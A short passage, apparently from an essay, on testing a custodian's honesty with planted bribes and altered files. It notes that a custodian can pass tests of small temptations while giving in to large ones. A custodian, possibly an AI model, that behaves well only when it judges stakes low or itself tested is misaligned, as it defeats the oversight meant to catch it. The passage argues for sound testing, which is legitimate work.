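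The entrant can come in on suspicion alone, so an honest custodian should welcome frequent inspections. The parties can also test the custodian directly. An examiner could arrange for someone to offer a bribe, or plant an altered file to see whether the custodian reports it. A custodian that gives in half the time would pass five independent tests only about 3 per cent of the time. But the tests have to resemble real temptations, because a custodian may report a $10,000 bribe and accept one of $5 million.
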